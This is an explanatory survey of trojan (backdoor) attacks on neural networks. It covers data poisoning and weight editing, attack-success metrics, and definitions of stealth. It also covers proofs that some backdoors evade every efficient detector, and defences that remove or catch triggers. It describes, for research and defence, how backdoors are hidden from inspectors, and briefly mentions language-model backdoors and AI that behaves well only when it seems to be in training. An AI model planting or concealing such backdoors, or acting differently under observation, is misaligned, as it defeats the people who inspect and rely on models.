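# Stealth and detectability of trojan attacks on neural networks

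## How a trojaned model works and who might inspect it

A trojan attack, or backdoor attack, hides a second behaviour in a neural network. The resulting trojaned (or backdoored) model works as its users expect unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern or change chosen by the attacker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually wants the classifier to put any picture with the trigger into one particular class, called the target class. Whether anyone would notice the trojan depends a good deal on how the attacker inserted it and on what the person checking the model can examine.

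In August 2017, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a firm hired to train a network could return one with a trigger built in. That December, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar result with a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the network and can only slip a few pictures into its training data. One of Chen's triggers was an image blended faintly over the whole picture, so later papers call that attack Blend. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), counts BadNets as the first attack of this kind and Chen's work as concurrent.

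### A ten-class example

An attacker might want a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including bird, cat and truck, to classify every photograph with a small white square in one corner as "bird". In the simplest version of the attack, the training set includes some photographs of trucks, cats and other non-birds that have the square and are labelled "bird". Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The network learns to use the square because nothing else predicts the label in those photographs, but it also learns the ordinary shapes and textures that predict the labels in the rest of the training set. It therefore classifies a truck correctly unless the photograph contains the square, in which case it classifies the truck as a bird.

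Gu and colleagues explain how a trojaned model can work by imagining three networks. One classifies inputs normally, another classifies them as the attacker wants, and the third detects the trigger and chooses between the other two. An attacker who has to deliver the architecture the customer specified can't add networks, but Gu and colleagues found that a single ordinary network could do all of this. In their handwritten-digit classifier, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger, and in a traffic-sign classifier, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

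People usually check a finished model by running it on held-out test pictures and accepting it if enough of the answers are right. Those pictures don't contain the trigger, so they test only the model's normal behaviour, and adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't help. Gu and colleagues trained 90 trojaned digit classifiers, one for every pair of a source digit and a different target digit, and compared each with a clean network that was right 99.5% of the time. On clean digits, the trojaned networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and in some cases it was lower. On digits with the trigger, they failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

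A trojan can noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The traffic-sign classifier had three classes, and its trojan made it classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A per-class accuracy report would reveal this 12-point loss in the attacker's target class, but only to a tester who knew what a clean model would have scored. When the sticker was a flower, average accuracy didn't fall.

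### Poisoning rate, benign accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose the ten-class network was trained on 50,000 photographs, and the tester has another 1,000 for testing, with 100 in each class. If the attacker altered 500 of the training photographs, the poisoning rate is 500/50,000, or 1%. If the network classifies 940 of the 1,000 clean test photographs correctly, its benign accuracy is 94%. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the tester adds the white square to the 900 test photographs that don't show birds and counts how many the network labels "bird". If it labels 873 of them "bird", the ASR is 873/900, or 97%.

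The 100 bird photographs are left out of that count because classifying a bird as "bird" is no evidence that the trigger worked. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) includes this exclusion in its definition. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, defines ASR as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs, but does not specify whether the birds count. If all 100 birds are classified as "bird", counting them raises a strong attack's ASR only from 97% to 97.3%. The difference is much larger after a successful defence. If only 9 of the 900 other photographs are still classified as "bird", counting the birds raises the ASR from 1% to 10.9%.

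The most common poisoning rates in the literature are 1% and 5%, according to Abad and colleagues, but much smaller ones can be enough. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition set of around 600,000, less than 0.01%, for an ASR above 90%. When the attacker poisons pictures from a single class, the size of that class limits the rate. In a data set with 100 equal classes, poisoning every picture in one class gives a rate of just 1%, so a low rate can still mean that a whole class was poisoned.

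### How the trojan gets in

The white-square example is a dirty-label attack, because a person who looks at a truck labelled "bird" will see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned photograph has a label that a person would agree with, so only pictures of birds carry the square. Turner and colleagues found that this restriction alone makes the attack largely ineffective, because the network can already recognise the birds by their shapes and gains little from using the square. Even at 25% poisoning, the ASR passed 50% for only one class. Their attack worked once they also altered the birds slightly, so that they were hard for the network to classify but still looked like birds to a person. Clean-label attacks remove the wrong label as a clue, but NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned examples.

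Both of these poison the data. An attacker who controls training can also change its code or settings, and one who holds a finished model can alter the weights. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues took existing networks without having their training data and retrained part of each one, which took minutes to hours. On average, the trojaned networks made 2.35% more errors on the original data, and when the trigger was added to the same data, they gave the attacker's answer 96.58% of the time. Checking every picture in the original training sets would not have revealed the trojan, because it was never in them.

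Data poisoning is still the most common method in the literature, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme on detecting trojans. Papers label the attacker's access inconsistently. The TrojAI report says that data poisoning often assumes "white-box" access, meaning that the attacker can manipulate the training set, while *IU* (2026), a paper on invisible triggers, calls data poisoning suitable for "black-box" scenarios because the attacker leaves the model's internals alone. Both describe much the same attacker, so it's safer to check what the attacker could change than to rely on the label.

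### Which class goes where

In the examples so far, the model classifies every triggered photograph as a bird. Attackers have other options, and the choice matters because many detectors are designed on the assumption that a trojan has exactly one target class.

| Attack | Triggers | Where triggered photographs go | A triggered cat becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target | One | Every class → bird | Bird |
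| Single-target, one source class | One | Truck → bird; the other classes stay as they are | Cat (no change) |
| Multi-target, separate triggers | One per target class | Every class → the class that belongs to the trigger | Bird with one trigger, ship with another |
| Multi-target, shared trigger | One | Animals → truck; vehicles → bird | Truck |
| All-to-all | One | Each class → the next in the list; truck → aeroplane | Deer |

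In 2017, Gu and colleagues used "single target" for an attack with one source class, whereas more recent papers such as *IU* use it for an attack that sends all triggered inputs to one label.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, write the attacker's rule as a function G(y), where y is the true class and G(y) is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the triggered picture. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the single-target attack on "bird" is G(y) = 2 for every y, and the all-to-all attack is G(y) = (y + 1) mod 10. The first has one target class and the second has ten, because the target classes are the different values G takes. What counts as a success in the ASR also depends on G, so under the all-to-all rule a triggered cat counts only if the model classifies it as a deer.

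Wang and colleagues regard an attack with separate triggers as essentially several single-target attacks in one model, so they say some defences made for a single target can still deal with it. A shared trigger is harder on the network, which has to recognise what is in the picture before it can apply the attacker's rule. This difficulty lowers the attack success rate (ASR) when little of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned, they measured an ASR of 87.8% for one target class, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues' all-to-all network gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered pictures. An evaluator who reads that an all-to-all attack evades a detector should therefore check how often the attack works.

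### The inspectors

A data curator sees the training pictures and their labels before a model is trained, and can search for examples that don't fit, such as those with wrong labels. Turner and colleagues tried this on a set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of which were dirty-label poison. They trained a classifier on 1,024 pictures they trusted, ran it on the whole set, and looked at the pictures whose labels were least plausible according to the classifier. The 300 least plausible included about 20 of the poisoned pictures, while a random 300 would on average contain fewer than one. That leaves about 80 in the set, but a single truck with a white square and the label "bird" may be enough to start an investigation. The curator can't see anything the attacker does later to the training code or the weights.

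The trainer also has the data and can see the loss on each example, the internal features and the weights at every step of training. Detectors can use this access to pick out training examples that the network learns or represents unusually. One method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, assumes that the network learns the trojan faster than its main task, which Wang and colleagues find reasonable for one target class and unreliable for several. A customer who outsources training may not be able to rely on the trainer to inspect the model, because in the BadNets scenario the trainer is the attacker.

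A buyer of a finished model has the weights and usually some clean pictures, but neither the training data nor the trigger. The buyer can try to find out whether the model contains a trojan, which is called model-level detection. One method is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small input change that makes the model assign many pictures to one class. Reading the weights is not enough, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they are matrices of numbers with no explicit meaning, whereas reading a suspicious program's code gives an analyst at least some information. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training, so most of the literature is written for people who did not make the model.

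Buyers also can't rely much on a model's source. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository with 39 models, and found that 22 entries listed no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a downloaded file. Another model's checksum didn't match its file, probably because of an innocent update. Although 49 users had starred that model, none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Even a correct checksum only proves that the file is the one its publisher posted. Retraining a model on one's own data doesn't reliably remove a trojan either. Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a trojaned US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean one, but its score fell to 61.6% when the signs carried the trigger.

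An operator runs the model and sees its live inputs, which eventually include the triggered ones. The operator can therefore use input-level detection, which checks each picture as it arrives and must be quick enough not to hold up the system. The operator may also see the trigger much more plainly than the curator did. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was hard to see only in the training set. The poisoned training pictures were faces with sunglasses blended in at 20% strength, while the pictures that later set off the trojan showed the glasses at full strength. With 57 poisoned pictures, the ASR was over 90%.

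## Stating what a trojan is hidden from

A claim that a trojan is stealthy can be tested only if it specifies an observer, what that observer can examine, and the test the observer runs. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses trigger was faint in the training pictures but plain in the live ones, so the same attack was well hidden from a data curator and badly hidden from an operator. Another laboratory can test the claim "A buyer who has the weights and 1,000 clean pictures, and who runs this trigger-inversion program, will not flag the model", but not the claim "The trojan is stealthy". In practice, "stealthy" usually has one of five meanings, and each leaves something unproved.

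### What "stealthy" usually means

In the least demanding sense, a trojan is stealthy if it leaves accuracy on benign inputs unchanged. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank can check accuracy on held-out applications, but if the classifier misbehaves on one application in a million, a test on 10,000 random applications has only about a 1% chance of including such a case. The firm could sell applicants a tiny change to their form, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank also can't learn from unchanged accuracy whether the weights show signs of a trojan.

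Stealth can also mean that people don't see the trigger. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, made triggers for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Each trigger picture looked very similar to the ordinary picture it came from, but the network's internal features for the two differed markedly. When the researchers did the same with handwritten digits, the changes were noticeable. They suggest that three colour channels may hide a change better than a single grey one. Triggers made the same way may therefore be invisible in one data set and visible in another, and software that examines the features may find them easily in both.

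Stealth can also mean that triggered inputs blend in among the internal features, the numbers a layer computes from each picture. The observer here is a trainer or buyer who can record those numbers. Inputs that blend in under one measurement may still stand out under another. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from its clean version on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the trojaned formula receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight, so an inspector who watches for a gate in an unusual state will see nothing odd when the trigger arrives. But if the inspector rewrites the formula in a logically equivalent form, one part of it turns on for the trigger and for very few other inputs. With 21 input bits, that part turns on for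 about one random input in a million.

Some claims of stealth concern the weights, and mean that the trojan adds no conspicuous neurons or parameters. Gu and colleagues' trojaned networks had neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, which a buyer could look for. But an attacker may not need to add any neurons. Tyukin and colleagues could remove any one of 85 of the 128 neurons in a late layer of their CIFAR-10 network without affecting performance on 1,000 validation pictures. They could replace one of these neurons with the trojan without changing the architecture, so counting neurons would not reveal it. Anyone who claims that a trojan's weights are inconspicuous still has to state which property the inspector measured and which clean networks supplied the comparison, because a neuron with ordinary weights can still have an unusual pattern of activity.

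In the remaining sense, a hidden trojan is one that evaded one or more named detectors. In 2021 Hong, Carlini and Kurakin created "handcrafted" backdoors by editing networks' weights, and said these backdoors "do not introduce artifacts". Goldwasser and colleagues object that this statement rests on beating the defences that existed at the time, and that the paper neither defines an artifact nor proves that there are none. They still think it plausible that some of these backdoors are undetectable in a formal sense. Hong and colleagues' experiments can't settle that, because they cover only the detectors, settings and models they tested.

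### Whether evading detectors is enough

There is still a good case for defining stealth by evasion. An operator has only a few detectors and limited time to decide whether to put a model into service. If the trojan evades all of those detectors, the model will go into service, even if some other test could have caught the trojan. Researchers can also measure evasion on any network they can run, including large ones that no theorem covers, and others can repeat the measurement and find out if it is wrong.

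The argument against defining stealth by a list of detectors is that the list is incomplete and keeps changing. An attack that beats every detector in one year may fail against one published in the next, even though the trojan is the same. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) warn that without formal definitions the field can turn into a cat-and-mouse game, with rival groups announcing ever stronger attacks and defences. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) judged that neither side yet had a clear upper hand. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) similarly criticises an early definition of a backdoor for being informal and guaranteeing nothing about detection. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also distinguishes success against selected defences from a provable guarantee.

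These objections are convincing against using evasion as a definition, but evasion is still worth measuring. The result "evaded these four detectors at these settings" remains true whatever anyone publishes later, and a buyer with those four detectors needs to know it. Shortening it to "undetectable" is misleading. A researcher who claims that a trojan is undetectable has to say which class of tests the claim covers, and two groups have tried to do that mathematically.

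### Hidden from the owner's validation set

*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) defines stealth relative to a single test. The model's owner keeps a secret list of inputs and the model's original outputs, and occasionally reruns the inputs to check that the outputs haven't changed. The attacker, perhaps a disgruntled member of the development team, can edit the model but can't see the list. The attack succeeds if the owner's check finds no change and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on a trigger input.

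In symbols, let F be the original model's score for the class in question and Fₐ the score after the edit. For some small tolerance ε and some large change Δ, the attack needs

- |F(u) − Fₐ(u)| ≤ ε for every input u in the validation set, and
- |F(u′) − Fₐ(u′)| ≥ Δ for the trigger u′.

This is a stricter test than benign accuracy. Accuracy can stay the same while a model gets some pictures newly right and others newly wrong, but the owner's check would catch both changes. With one common type of neuron, ε can be exactly zero, so a successful attack does not change the validation outputs. The 2021 version's definition lets the attacker know an upper limit on the size of the list, and the journal version drops that requirement.

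Tyukin and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the probability that such an attack succeeds. Each input has a position in the model's feature space, given by n numbers. The edit affects only a region of that space, and the attack fails if any of the M validation inputs lies in the region. The probability of failure is therefore at most M times the chance that a single input does. If the attacker can place the trigger exactly where intended, that chance shrinks roughly as

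(1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2).

Here δ measures how far out the trigger's features lie, relative to a ball containing the features of all the validation inputs, and γ measures how narrowly the edit responds to the trigger. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the bound on the attacker's risk, the number of features n is in the exponent, while the size of the validation set is only a multiplier. An owner who doubles the validation set at most doubles the bound, and a richer feature space can easily cancel out the increase.

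The bound also depends heavily on how accurately the attacker can place the trigger. The table shows Tyukin and colleagues' figures for n = 200, M = 2,500, δ = 1/3 and γ = 0.9. The placement error α is the distance between the intended and actual positions, as a fraction of δ.

| Placement error α | Guaranteed success, any fixed validation set | Guaranteed success, randomly drawn validation set |
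|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | None | 88.6% |
| 0.20 | None | 14.8% |

"None" means that the bound falls below zero and is uninformative; the attack may still succeed. Both columns assume that inputs with the required features exist and that the attacker's search finds one. The right-hand column also assumes that the validation inputs are drawn at random and that their features don't cluster too tightly.

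An attacker can raise the guarantee towards 100% in a feature space of any size by pushing γ and δ towards 1 and α towards 0. For one type of neuron, however, the weights grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so an edit that is better hidden from the validation set may be easier for an inspector to notice in the weights.

In experiments, the attack was less reliable than the best guarantees might suggest. Tyukin and colleagues tried 20 attacks that added a neuron to the CIFAR-10 network, and 13 passed a check against 1,000 validation pictures. In the other seven, at least one validation picture set off the new neuron. On handwritten digits, all 20 attacks worked when they added a neuron, and 17 worked when they replaced an existing one. Restricting the attack to fewer feature dimensions reduced these successes to 10 and 8. The successes recovered fully when the trigger's features lay further out,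 with δ at 2/3 instead of 1/3.

This kind of stealth is narrower than it sounds. The theorem concerns one trigger input and its close neighbours, whereas a white square trigger works on almost any photograph. The test also requires the model's outputs from before the attack, which someone who bought an already trojaned model doesn't have. An owner who has the original model can do better than rerun a list of inputs. Tyukin and colleagues recommend hashing the network to detect changes, as a checksum does for a downloaded file, and pruning idle neurons so that an attacker has fewer to exploit.

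### Hidden from every efficient test

Goldwasser and colleagues define stealth against all efficient tests at once. They compare an honest training algorithm with a malicious one that returns a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly and so change the model's answer. A detector receives a model from one of the two algorithms and outputs 1 if it judges that the model contains a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector D that runs in polynomial time,

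|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. Polynomial time is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible": the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers call this property computational indistinguishability. It implies unchanged accuracy, because measuring accuracy on random examples is one of the efficient tests.

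Undetectability can be defined against a black-box or a white-box detector. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and read the answers, while a white-box detector also has the training data and the full description of the model, including its weights. Here the terms describe the detector's access, whereas in *IU* they described the attacker's. White-box undetectability is stricter because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a detector with the weights can run every query that a black-box detector can and also inspect the model.

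The black-box theorem covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can use these to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model in the proof responds to inputs that contain a valid signature, so nobody without the key can find an input on which it differs from the original, even if they have the weights. But someone with the weights might still see that the model contains a signature checker, because the construction hides the trigger and not the trojan's presence. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a similar backdoor for language models. No efficient attacker can find its trigger from the weights, but the design falls short of full white-box undetectability.

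The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. One applies to networks with a single hidden layer of cosine units, trained with the Random Fourier Features method, and the other to networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In both, the hidden layer's weights are drawn at random, and the malicious trainer tampers only with that draw. The trainer can use the agreed data and algorithm, and can even reveal the random numbers afterwards. The proof for cosine networks assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution, as does much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a group of fully connected points planted in a large random graph. A detector that worked on either kind of network would disprove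 the corresponding assumption.

The theorems prove that some specially designed backdoors are undetectable. They don't prove this for ordinary trojans, such as one created by data poisoning with a white square as the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually fail their definition of undetectability, and they point to spectral defences, which look for the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a network's features.

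The white-box proofs also depend on the models being simple. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that weights from a known random distribution give the detection problem a natural null hypothesis, a precise definition of a clean model. It also notes that using a single layer avoids the question of how a signal travels through many. Most networks in use start from random weights, but training then changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept, and they leave open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general.

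Another gap is that their detector inspects the model without seeing any of the attacker's triggered inputs, whereas an operator may see many. In the white-box constructions, the change to the input is always the same, so an observer who identifies it once can activate the backdoor on any other input.

If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out an efficient test that catches every possible backdoor. A model from an untrusted trainer may therefore still have a backdoor even if tests find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users of such a model must assume the risk of a backdoor, and that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

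### Removing a trojan without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues examined three ways a customer could guard against a backdoor and found a weakness in each. The customer could demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since the white-box attack only needs control of those. The customer could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the researchers prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as an equivalent one of similar size that further training by gradient descent leaves unchanged. Or the customer could average the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. That works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change.

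In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues take a different approach. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for 7 + u and 5 − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. The user never asks for 7 + 5 directly, so it doesn't matter if someone has corrupted that particular answer.

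To apply this to a trained model, the defender needs to know how the right answers to different inputs relate to each other. The guarantees therefore assume that the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't have to trust the model, only check that it is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of random examples.

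For labels close to a linear function, the method can clean one answer at a time without any labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. Learning the function from scratch would take more examples as n grew. To guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, that is 2,000 times stricter than the guarantee for the cleaned answer. The attacker can still choose where within δ of the clean answer the result falls. A refined version removes this bias on average and loses less accuracy, provided that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

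This answers cryptographic undetectability, because the guarantee holds even when detection is impossible. But it doesn't yet help with photographs, because whether a picture shows a cat is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and nobody has shown that it belongs to any of the other classes the theorems cover. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in the future.

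### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues have the defender judge a model and an input together, as an operator would, because a model on its own may reveal nothing. In their game, the attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker then produces an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which after reading the function's full description.

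With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than one over the VC dimension. The strategy is to learn a fresh function from the suspect function's answers on random inputs, use it to predict the answer on the input in question, and compare. Repeating this and taking a vote makes it reliable. If the altered function differs from the clean one on very few inputs, the fresh copy will probably never meet any of them, and so it gives the clean answer.

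That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender limited to polynomial time can still protect any class that can be learned efficiently. They also show that protecting a class can take less computation than learning it. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect decision trees of moderate size by checking how deep in the tree an input ends up, which takes about as long as running the tree once. An input that ends up unusually deep is suspicious, because a branch that very few inputs reach has to be long.

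For general circuits of polynomial size, however, they prove that efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Neural networks can represent such circuits, but this doesn't mean that ordinary training produces scrambled ones, and the researchers think training is unlikely to produce their construction.

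The positive results depend on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues say that if the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. In most image attacks in the literature, the attacker does choose the trigger, usually a pattern that works on many pictures. The researchers acknowledge a similar mismatch with the problem that interests them most, an AI system that learns to behave well only when it seems to be in training. In the 2024 work on removal, by contrast, the attacker picks the input but not the true labels. The two sets of guarantees therefore cover different situations, and an evaluator can't combine them into one.

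### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to extend white-box undetectability beyond one hidden layer. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to hide backdoors in a much wider range of networks, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes obfuscation as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in this approach even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer who expected an ordinary network would find such a model strange even without a backdoor.

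Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 result for cosine networks. The result shows that nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor, but it doesn't address whether someone without the key could do equal damage. An efficient algorithm can find harmful changes to the input that are stronger than those the key provides, so the key gives the trainer no advantage over an outsider.

Their own theorem covers deep networks and gives a different kind of guarantee. The honest and backdoored models are statistically close, so even a detector with unlimited computing power and all the weights does little better than chance at telling them apart. The theorem requires that the network's first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the inputs into fewer numbers, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range.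 Pixel values meet the last condition, but most image classifiers fail the first because they train their first layer.

The detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this bound is about 0.1, which is small but far from negligible in the cryptographic sense. The guarantee therefore covers a broader class of detectors than the 2022 one but allows a larger difference between the two kinds of model.

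The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a distant one to which the network gives almost the same output. In a demonstration on pictures of ankle boots, the network's outputs for a picture and a heavily altered version of it were much closer than its outputs for two ordinary pictures. Honestly trained networks that meet the conditions also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find one without the backdoor. Finding a pair is therefore strong evidence that the trainer planted a backdoor, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could reveal one to prove who made the model. An attacker could use the pairs to get an altered input past a system that relies on similarity, but the theorem doesn't provide a trigger that makes a network classify trucks as birds, as a trojan with a target class would.

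Bogdanov and colleagues point to two other constructions from 2026, for image classifiers closer to those in use. One is proven computationally undetectable in pre-trained classifiers, under an assumption related to the one for the 2022 ReLU networks. The other works in a modern classifier's internal features, and tests against several defences support its robustness.

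## Measuring traces in inputs, features and parameters

Ordinary trojans aren't designed to be provably undetectable, and they leave traces. A researcher who has the trigger can measure these traces in the triggered picture, the features that the network computes from it, and the network's parameters. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured all three for ten attacks and found that an attack that left a small trace in one place often left a large one in another.

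All but one of these measurements require the trigger or the list of poisoned training images. A buyer of the model has neither, so they can't use these measurements to detect an attack. The measurements are meant for someone who can run a published attack and wants to know where it leaves traces.

### Inputs

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. If dᵢ is the amount by which the trigger changes the i-th number, three common measures of the change are

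- ℓ₁ = Σ|dᵢ|, the total change;
- ℓ₂ = √(Σdᵢ²), which gives large changes more weight;
- ℓ∞ = max|dᵢ|, the largest single change.

The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms can rank two triggers in opposite orders. A square of nine pixels changes 27 colour values. If each changes by 0.5, the square has an ℓ₁ norm of 13.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5. A faint tint that changes all 3,072 values in an image by 0.01 has an ℓ₁ norm of 30.7 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01. Tajalli and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The BadNets patch had an ℓ₁ norm of 13.3, against 24.3 for BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in a picture. The ℓ∞ norms were 0.839 for the patch and 0.020 for BppAttack. A paper that reports only one norm can therefore make either kind of trigger look smaller than the other, depending on which norm it reports.

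The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of dᵢ². For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE),

in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. The square scores 26.6 and the tint 40. PSNR always ranks triggers in the same order as MSE, so a paper that reports both has really made one measurement.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures, x and y, by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

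SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is a window's average value, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, and the constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical pictures score 1. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead measures a distance, which is 0 for identical pictures. The evaluator runs both pictures through a fixed network trained on other images and adds up the weighted differences between their features at several layers.

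SSIM and LPIPS are meant to predict what a person would notice. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, used LPIPS and a similar score to define invisibility. One of their triggers sits in the least significant bits of the colour values, where people can't see it. They note that hiding data there disturbs the natural distribution of the bits, which software can detect. Asking people is more direct. The project page for *WaNet*, an attack that slightly warps the picture, describes a human inspection test in which WaNet beat earlier attacks by a wide margin.

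The evaluator also has to choose which images to measure, because some attacks, such as Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, use a weaker trigger in training than in deployment. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus attack's trigger had a PSNR of 24.2 in training and 14.9 in deployment, where the largest change to any one value was three times as large. Image size also affects PSNR. DFBA, another of the ten attacks, uses a patch of fixed size, so its PSNR rose from 25.3 on CIFAR-10 to 33.1 on the larger images of Imagenette, although the total change was the same.

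### Features

Researchers usually take a picture's features from the penultimate layer, the one just before the output layer. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, this layer produces 512 numbers per picture. If the trojan leaves a large trace in these features, those of triggered pictures lie apart from those of clean ones.

The silhouette score measures how cleanly the two groups separate. For picture i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other pictures in its own group and b(i) its average distance to the pictures in the other group. Then

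s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

and the score is the average over all pictures. It is close to 1 when clean and poisoned pictures form two tight, distant clusters, and close to 0 or negative when they mix.

A sliced-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the distributions of clean and triggered features are. The evaluator projects the features onto a line, sorts the clean and triggered values separately, and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. If the clean values are 1, 2 and 6 and the triggered ones are 2, 4 and 9, the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and the distance along that line is 2. The evaluator then averages the distances over many random lines. Tajalli and colleagues use a version called DSWD, which replaces the random lines with the directions along which the classifier separates the classes.

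They also introduce the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI), which treats the poisoned pictures from each source class as a separate group. Let B be the clean pictures of the target class and P the poisoned pictures from one source class. For each source class,

DBI = (S(B) + S(P)) / M(B, P),

where S is the average distance from a group's members to its centre and M is the distance between the two centres. CDBI is the average over the source classes. A higher value means that the groups overlap more, so the footprint is smaller.

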